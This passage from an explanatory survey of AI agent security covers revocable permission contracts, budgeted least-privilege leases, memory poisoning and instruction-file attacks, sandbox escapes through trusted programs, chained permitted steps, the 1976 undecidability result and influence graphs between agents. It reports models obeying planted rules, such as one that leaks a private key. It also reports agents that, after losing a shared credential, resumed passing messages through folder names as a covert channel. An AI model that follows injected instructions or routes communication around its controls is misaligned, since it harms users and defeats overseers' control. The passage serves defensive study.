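In the PORTICO example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it over to another. At first, it can use only the first file, its tests and the command that runs them. A contract written in advance allows the agent to request the second file. When it does, PORTICO checks the contract and issues a handle, a reference that works only while the permission is active, which the agent uses to edit the file. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the agent's options, and any later attempt to use it fails.

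PORTICO does not count the agent's own statements as evidence in these decisions, so the agent cannot renew its access by claiming that it still needs the file. PORTICO accepts test results only from tests it launched itself, and it ignores the model's claims that part of the work is complete.

To test revocation separately, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that grants the same permissions at the same moments but never withdraws them. Both completed all ten test runs. PORTICO blocked all ten attempts to reread a file after the permission had ended, while the other version allowed them. In six further cases, the other version allowed writes to a file through an old handle, and PORTICO blocked every attempt. These results confirm that the mechanism works, but they don't show how often an agent would try to reuse old access.

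Tighter control made the agent less successful. On tasks that required going beyond the initial files, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs (87%) with PORTICO and 180 (97%) with a fixed list of permissions. In additional runs, it completed 31 of 42 with PORTICO and all 42 with the version without revocation. Some contracts ended access too early or provided no way to regain it, and sometimes the model didn't request access again.

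PORTICO recorded no forbidden actions in its main tests, but that result is much less surprising because the same contract determined both what it blocked and what counted as forbidden. In 14 tasks on real software projects, even an agent with full access took no forbidden action, so those tests show that PORTICO can work on ordinary code but not that it made the agent safer.

### Elastic least privilege

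Withdrawing an agent's access to a file doesn't remove the file's contents from its context, so the agent could still publish private code it read earlier. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, by Parkinson and colleagues, addresses this by recording every risky property a session has ever had. An agent that has read private data still counts as having sensitive data after its access ends.

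In one proposal, the agent starts with a small baseline of authority and requests more as it needs it. The owner sets the most it may have, and the organisation forbids certain operations and combinations of operations. Each extra permission is a lease that expires. In the proposal's illustrative settings, permission to read lasts up to 60 minutes and permission to write up to 20.

Leases also cost units from a budget that refills over time. The cost rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. Let φ be the share of that combination's properties that the session already has. The multiplier is s = 1/(1 − φ). For the Rule of Two, which forbids combining all three properties, this gives:

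| Risky properties in the session | φ | Multiplier s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 |
| Three | 1 | Refused |

With three properties, the formula would divide by zero, which represents an infinite cost. The system checks for forbidden combinations before it calculates a price, so an agent cannot get the third property, whatever its budget.

Suppose an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline already includes untrusted input, because anyone can post an issue, so the multiplier starts at 1.5. Read access counts as one unit of power, so it uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute. Write access counts as three more units of power and lets the agent change something public, which raises the multiplier to 3. Read and write access together therefore use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units per minute.

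To save its budget, an agent would first request permission to read the code and find the fault, then request permission to write, and return both permissions when it finishes. In the illustration, this uses 93 units and the agent can write for six minutes. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 240 units. The 93 units include a small penalty for repeated requests, so a hijacked agent that gathers permissions one at a time uses up its budget faster.

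Parkinson and colleagues also simulate such an agent. It reads eight private repositories before its budget blocks a ninth. It then asks for 22 more, which the owner sees as one combined request for private code during a task that only involves summarising issues. The agent tries twice to publish the code, and the ban on the forbidden combination stops it both times, even after its access to the code has ended.

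This proposal has not been evaluated. The researchers chose the simulation's settings to make it easy to follow, and they leave open whether a real model would respond to the costs. A model could ignore the costs, or save its budget by doing the task badly. The limits on authority would still hold, but only if everything the agent can do goes through the system that issues permissions. A forgotten token like the one at PocketOS would let the agent bypass that system.

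The budget also limits how much authority an agent has over time, but it does not limit the damage the agent can do with that authority. Copying a private repository, for example, may take only seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore want irreversible actions to be either forbidden or subject to approval each time.

### Who writes the policy

All these designs need someone to decide what a task requires, and nobody can do this reliably in advance for an open-ended task, as Christodorescu and colleagues' GitLab example showed. A policy that is too narrow stops the agent from doing its work, while one broad enough for every possible task leaves an attacker plenty of access to exploit.

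A model can infer the policy from the request, as Progent does at the start of a task. This works when the request states what it needs, such as a request to summarize one repository's issues. It fails for "do what Alice's email asks", because the necessary information is in the email, which may also contain an attack. Surapani and colleagues describe PAuth, which derives permissions from separate parts of a request, but they warn that how to divide a request can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may ask for too much.

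A system can also adjust the policy during the task. Narrowing it is safe and easy to automate, as when Progent limits Slack posts to one recipient. But narrowing can't add a permission that the initial policy lacked, and starting with a broad policy leaves the agent exposed until the system determines which permissions to remove. Expanding the policy requires a trustworthy approver or a rule written in advance.

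Prepared contracts can reduce the work for recurring tasks. Santos-Grueiro reports that eight templates reproduced 35 of the 36 contract structures he had set aside for testing, but he did not measure how long people take to write or review contracts. PORTICO also enforces contracts as written, so if a contract permits access to the wrong file, that access would pass every check.

Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the system learn from the agent's use of permissions, proposing to add those it repeatedly needs to the baseline and remove those it doesn't use. The owner decides in both cases, because frequent use doesn't prove that permanent access is safe. Even so, a series of reasonable additions could gradually recreate the excess authority the system was meant to prevent.

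Deployers can also make the task less open-ended. Nine of the 35 participants in *The Perils of Agency* reported controlling which data and tools their agents could access. One participant replaced a fully adaptable agent with a "predefined workflow". That makes the policy much easier to write, but the product can no longer work out how to handle requests its developers did not expect.

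## Risks that current designs leave open

Isolation, limits on authority, and approval each deal with part of the harm in Goel's six risk classes. In the table, "prevented" means the harm can't happen while the control works as designed, "reduced" means the harm becomes less likely or less serious, and "untouched" means the control makes almost no difference. These ratings are judgements based on the available tests and incidents, not measurements.

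| Risk class | Isolation | Authority limits | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-intent mismatch | Reduced: a powerful tool can damage only what the sandbox lets it reach | Reduced: deployers can remove surplus tools, but a shell that the job needs stays powerful | Reduced: a reviewer can refuse an odd command, but reviewers tire |
| Ambient authority leakage | Reduced: the host's credentials stay outside, but any that someone passes into the sandbox still work | Prevented: an environment that holds only what the task needs has no surplus to use | Reduced: a reviewer may not know which credentials a command will use |
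| Indirect secret exposure | Reduced: egress rules block some exits, but logs often leave by a permitted one | Reduced: an agent can't leak a key it never holds, but a pipeline it starts may print its own | Untouched: the request doesn't show what the log will contain |
| State persistence and propagation | Reduced: writes outside the workspace fail, but those inside it last | Reduced: read-only access stops some changes, but a permitted change outlives the token | Reduced: a reviewer can refuse a change to a settings file, but many setups allow workspace edits without asking |
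| Prompt injection | Reduced: the agent still reads the hostile text but can do less harm | Reduced: a hijacked agent has only the task's authority | Reduced: reviewers catch some of the resulting calls |
| Composition and chaining | Reduced: the sandbox stops steps that cross its boundary | Reduced: rules about sequences stop the chains their author foresaw | Untouched: each request looks harmless when it arrives |

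Only one of the 18 marks is "prevented", and it depends on someone knowing exactly what the task needs. The controls are weakest against persistent state, where the harm comes after the check, and composition, where it comes from several steps that each pass the check. Trusted programs outside the sandbox may also act on files the agent wrote, and agents with separate limits may share a service. These two related problems have no row of their own in the table.

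### State that outlasts the session

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory may store the claim as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its prompt.

Each check along the way can pass. The agent saves the preference as a line of text in a place where it is allowed to write. At the start of a later session, the harness may load that line together with the user's real preferences, and the line may not be marked as coming from a stranger. The agent then forwards the invoice with a tool it needs for ordinary work.

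*MemoryDojo* tested five open-source memory systems with an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. In each run, the agent worked through a series of separate tasks, such as banking or travel planning. It began each task with a fresh prompt plus whatever the memory system retrieved. The researchers added hostile text to only one tool result, during the first task. They also tested a version of the text that another model had refined for each memory system.

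| Memory system | Runs with a later success, plain → refined text | First tasks affected, refined text | Later tasks affected, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7% → 71.0% | 19.4% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% → 30.1% | 4.3% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 16.7% → 50.5% | 25.8% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% → 39.8% | 9.7% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 38.7% → 66.7% | 24.7% | 29.8% |

In all five systems, the refined text took effect in a larger share of later tasks than of first tasks, even though the agent read the original text only in the first task. An injection test that ends with the session would therefore understate the danger. The plain text showed the opposite pattern, so a test that used only unsophisticated attacks wouldn't reveal the stronger delayed effect.

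Most of the systems stored the hostile text almost every time, and they differed more in how often they retrieved it. With the plain text, A-MEM retrieved it for about 90% of later tasks and Graphiti for about 33%. Graphiti returns short facts drawn from its storage. In one run the researchers inspected, those facts left out the instruction, though the full text was still stored there.

Deleting the original entry may not remove the instruction from memory. If the agent follows the instruction, the memory system records what the agent did, and that record can also contain the instruction. In A-MEM, at least one such record was involved in about 63% of the later tasks for which the refined text resurfaced.

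The attack was weaker in longer runs that mixed different kinds of work and began with about 50 harmless conversations in memory. It affected fewer than 6% of later tasks in every system and none in Letta. But it succeeded at least once in 45% of the runs with Memora, because each run included many tasks on which it could succeed.

Coding agents also keep instructions in ordinary files. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, and Codex loads AGENTS.md. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted harmful rules in such files in an invented user's workspace, then gave the agents routine tasks, with ten trials for each combination. They planted the rules themselves because, in early attempts, they couldn't reliably get the agents to write the rules after reading hostile outside content.

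This doesn't contradict the *MemoryDojo* results, because those memory systems process a record of every session automatically, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade the agent to save anything. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares two agents and also finds that the one designed to save and retrieve memories more freely is easier to poison. A user who copies someone else's instruction file from the internet can also add a hostile rule without any attack on the agent.

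One planted rule was an instruction to add code that would reveal the user's private key. Claude Opus 4.7 never followed it, but when Gadgil and colleagues ran several sessions in a row, the rule was still in the file at the end of every trial. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it in eight of ten single-session trials. In the repeated sessions, Haiku's rate rose from six in ten to ten in ten, apparently because the code it had written in the first session made the rule look like normal practice. A user who switches to a cheaper model could therefore activate a rule that the better model had refused.

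The Codex models often deleted this rule. But GPT-5.2 moved a different rule, an instruction to install an outdated package with known flaws, into the file that Codex loads automatically. In the trials that used only the package rule, GPT-5.2 itself never installed the package, so a test based only on its actions would have scored those trials as successes for the defence.

The best partial remedy is a fresh environment for each task. NVIDIA recommends managing a sandbox's life cycle so that code and secrets don't accumulate in it. A fresh environment removes anything the agent left on the machine, but the finished work has to be saved elsewhere. A coding agent usually saves it to a repository that also contains the files that guide the agent in its next session. Discarding the agent's memory as well would protect the user, but the user would have to explain everything again each time.

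A filter could instead check each entry before the agent saves it. *MemPoison* (2026) finds that such checks "degrade sharply beyond direct corruption". Some entries become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together, and others stay dormant until a particular situation triggers them, so a filter that judges one entry at a time has little to detect. In tests that planted false memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that instructions warning the model about such memories worked inconsistently across models and against attackers who adapted.

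Gadgil and colleagues propose that a person review every change to the most influential files, and that less trusted files supply facts but never override safety rules. They tested neither idea. Reviewing a few important files seems manageable, though frequent updates by the agent would tire reviewers as other approvals do. Withdrawing permissions at the end of a subtask, as Santos-Grueiro's PORTICO does, wouldn't remove a line the agent had already written to a file.

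### Trusted software that acts on the agent's files

Programs other than the agent can also act on a planted file. Editors, version-control tools and other programs on a developer's machine routinely read project files, and some run commands they find there. These programs often run outside the agent's sandbox with all the developer's permissions.

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describe seven ways around the limits of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The researchers work at Pillar Security, which presented the seven case studies at the Black Hat security conference, according to a commentary for SC Media by its chief executive, Ziv Karliner. They group the causes into four kinds:

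- **Lists of forbidden actions.** A sandbox that allows everything except what its rules forbid depends on its authors having thought of every dangerous feature of the operating system.
- **Settings that contain commands.** The agent may edit a project's settings, and a trusted program later runs what they contain.
- **Commands approved by name.** A command that normally only displays information may do more when the agent adds certain options.
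- **Services outside the sandbox.** A background service with broad rights accepts the agent's request and does what the agent could not do itself.

As described, four of the seven cases follow the same pattern. The agent writes a file it has permission to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox runs it or acts on its contents. The agent's process never leaves the sandbox, so a stronger kernel barrier around that process would make no difference. The trusted program becomes a confused deputy, using its privileges on behalf of the agent or whoever has hijacked the agent.

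Cursor's developers and OpenAI fixed the flaws in their tools. Google classed the two Antigravity findings as valid but downgraded them because they were hard to exploit, and The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Google had not patched them. Google objects that the user first has to trust a hostile repository or fall for some other trick. Pillar, which sells a product that monitors this kind of handoff, replies that developers open unfamiliar repositories all the time. Both can be right. The case studies show that each route exists, but they don't report how often an attack would succeed.

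One remedy is to run the helper programs under the same limits as the agent. NVIDIA recommends putting the whole editor in the sandbox, along with everything it starts, and running it as a separate user where possible. This would have contained much of the harm in the four cases, but the agent's files may later reach programs with different limits. The developer may open the finished project in another editor, a colleague may download it, or a build pipeline may run it with production credentials.

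NVIDIA's rule against agents editing configuration files would stop some of these attacks earlier if the sandbox recognises every such file. In one of the Cursor cases, the attack got past rules that identified protected files by location. Coding agents also have to write files that other programs will run. If a user asks an agent to repair a failing build, it may have to change the build script, and no rule based on file type can distinguish a repair from an attack.

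Cohen and colleagues also want systems to record whether each file came from a user, a repository or an agent, so that an editor could ask before running anything an agent wrote. The record would have to survive copying, renaming and uploading to a repository, and a person would still have to judge whether the code was safe. Karliner argues that the security boundary has to include every system that can "receive, trust, or act on" an agent's output. For a coding agent at a software company, that boundary could include most of the company's machines and eventually those of its customers.

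### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden one

These attacks work because each program follows its own rules and nobody checks the sequence. The same problem can occur when a single agent performs two ordinary file operations.

Suppose a retailer lets suppliers upload price lists, and an agent copies the prices into the retailer's catalogue. The retailer has set these permissions:

| | Supplier A's uploads | A's price file | B's price file |
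|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | Write | None | None |
| Agent | Read | Write | Write |

Supplier A uploads a price list with a note that the prices belong in supplier B's file. The agent reads the upload and writes the prices to B's file, and it has permission to do both. Supplier A has now changed a competitor's prices, even though the access table hasn't changed and no entry in it gives A access to B's file.

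Neither permission was excessive, because the agent needs both to do its job. But the permissions determine only who may write to B's file, not who may decide what goes into it. If someone foresees this problem, the retailer can fix it by having an ordinary program choose the destination from the supplier's sign-in, so that nothing in the upload can change it.

If the agent may also edit the file that lists who can change which prices, another misleading note might lead it to add Supplier A to B's list. A could then change B's prices without the agent. Before deploying such a system, the retailer would want to know whether any sequence of permitted steps could have this result.

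### The undecidability result of 1976

In 1976, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no single procedure can answer this question for every system. Their model represents permissions as a table like the retailer's, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might access, and a set of rights in each cell. Commands change the table. A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, performs a series of basic operations, each of which adds or deletes a right or creates or removes a row or column.

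A command leaks a right if it adds that right to a table cell that did not contain it. A starting table is safe for the right if no sequence of commands can leak it. An owner who deliberately shares a file also "leaks" a right by this definition, so an analyst would first exclude the people the owner trusts.

The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model that can carry out any computer program. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed how to build a protection system whose table stores the machine's memory and whose commands carry out its steps. They arranged the commands so that a right leaks exactly when the program stops. A procedure that could decide safety for every protection system could therefore decide whether any program stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

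An algorithm can always decide safety in some restricted systems, such as those where each command performs only one basic operation. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the original paper's proof about how hard that case is, but the general result stands. Safety is also decidable if commands can't create new rows or columns, because the table then has only finitely many possible states.

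A finite number of possible states can still be far too large to check one by one. With 10 agents, 100 resources and three kinds of right, the table of rights has 10 × 100 × 3 = 3,000 entries, each of which may be present or absent, which gives 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible states.

Deciding safety in practice requires rules with a helpful structure. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, reports that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. In this take-grant model, a program can take rights from something it has a "take" right over, grant its own rights to something it has a "grant" right over, create new objects, and give up rights. Programs can create any number of objects, but they must all follow these four fixed rules.

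The 1976 result shows that no single method works for all systems, but it may still be possible to analyse a particular one, such as the retailer's. A deployer can choose a system that an algorithm can check, for example by forbidding agents to create accounts, tokens or helper agents. But many agents are useful partly because they can create such things, and an agent with a shell can run programs whose effects don't fit a short list of rules.

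Even a perfect safety check would miss Supplier A's original attack, because the agent had the right to write to B's file from the start and no right leaked. A system has to track data as well as rights to catch this attack.

Checks on whole sequences do this in part. A rule like those in Ji and colleagues' SEAgent could block a write that follows from an unverified upload. In the retailer's case, it would also block every legitimate price update, because the agent's job is to turn uploads into catalogue entries. The retailer would have to mark some uploads as trusted or write a narrower rule for this chain. The check can also miss the link to the upload if the agent saves the prices in a working file and a later session finishes the job, unless the file keeps a reliable record of its source.

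### Agents that share services

When several agents work for one company, an attack can be split across them while each agent stays within its own limits. Suppose a support agent that can't deploy software reads customers' messages and writes summaries on an internal wiki. A release agent can deploy software and reads the wiki, but never the messages themselves. A hostile message can still reach the wiki through the support agent's summary and influence what the release agent deploys.

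This also gets around Meta's Rule of Two. Both agents can make changes, but the support agent also handles untrusted input and the release agent also has sensitive access. Each has only two of the three risky properties, provided that the company regards its own wiki as trusted, but together they have all three.

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege is too narrow if it covers only what each agent can access. An agent may also be able to influence other agents, or to approve access for someone else that it lacks itself. He proposes drawing a graph of influence, with a link from one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read. Agents that can message each other directly are linked in both directions, since even a reply to a request can contain a hostile instruction.

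A link stays in the graph only if it could matter enough. Parisel treats the company as a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, departments at depth 1 and smaller units below them. For two resources, let D be the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and let F be a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. The distance between them is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Suppose the wiki belongs to the support department and the release agent can also read production settings in operations. The smallest unit containing both is the whole company, so D = 0. With F = 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. If both resources were in one department, D would be 1 and the distance would be about 0.22 (1.75 × 1/8). The score for a link through a shared resource is the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. With a threshold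 of 0.5, the link from the support agent to the release agent stays in the graph, so the support agent's "effective autonomy" includes the release agent's power to deploy.

The graph shows where influence could pass, but Parisel is clear that it doesn't show that any occurs. The company also has to choose the threshold. If 20 agents can all read and write the same wiki, there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible links, so a low threshold may flag nearly all of them and a high one may miss an important one. The method has not yet been tested on deployed agents. Its main use is to show a security team which pairs of agents to examine more closely.

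Limits on quantity have the same weakness. In Parkinson and colleagues' simulation, a hijacked agent's budget ran out after it had read eight private repositories. Ten agents with separate budgets of that size could read 80 between them and collect the contents in a shared folder. A company could give the agents a joint budget, but then one busy or hijacked agent could use up the others' share.

*PerMIT* (2026) notes that shared memory can contaminate other users' sessions even when nobody intends it to. For example, an agent might store one team's habit of skipping a slow test as a general rule, and other teams' agents would then skip it too. A filter for hostile text would not catch this because the stored rule isn't hostile.

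The best partial remedy is to give each agent its own credentials and storage. The wiki could then record which agent wrote each page, and the release agent could ignore pages based on customers' messages. If one agent went wrong, staff could cut off its access without stopping the rest. When agents share credentials, it is much harder to tell which one wrote a page or to cut off only one of them.

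Separate credentials don't stop agents from communicating through a service they can all still use. After OpenAI withdrew the shared credential in July, its agents resumed exchanging messages by writing them in folder names. This is a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry messages, and Santos-Grueiro excludes such channels from PORTICO's guarantees. Separate storage closes more of these channels, but agents that work on the same project have to share at least the project, and any file that one agent can write and another can read can carry an instruction.
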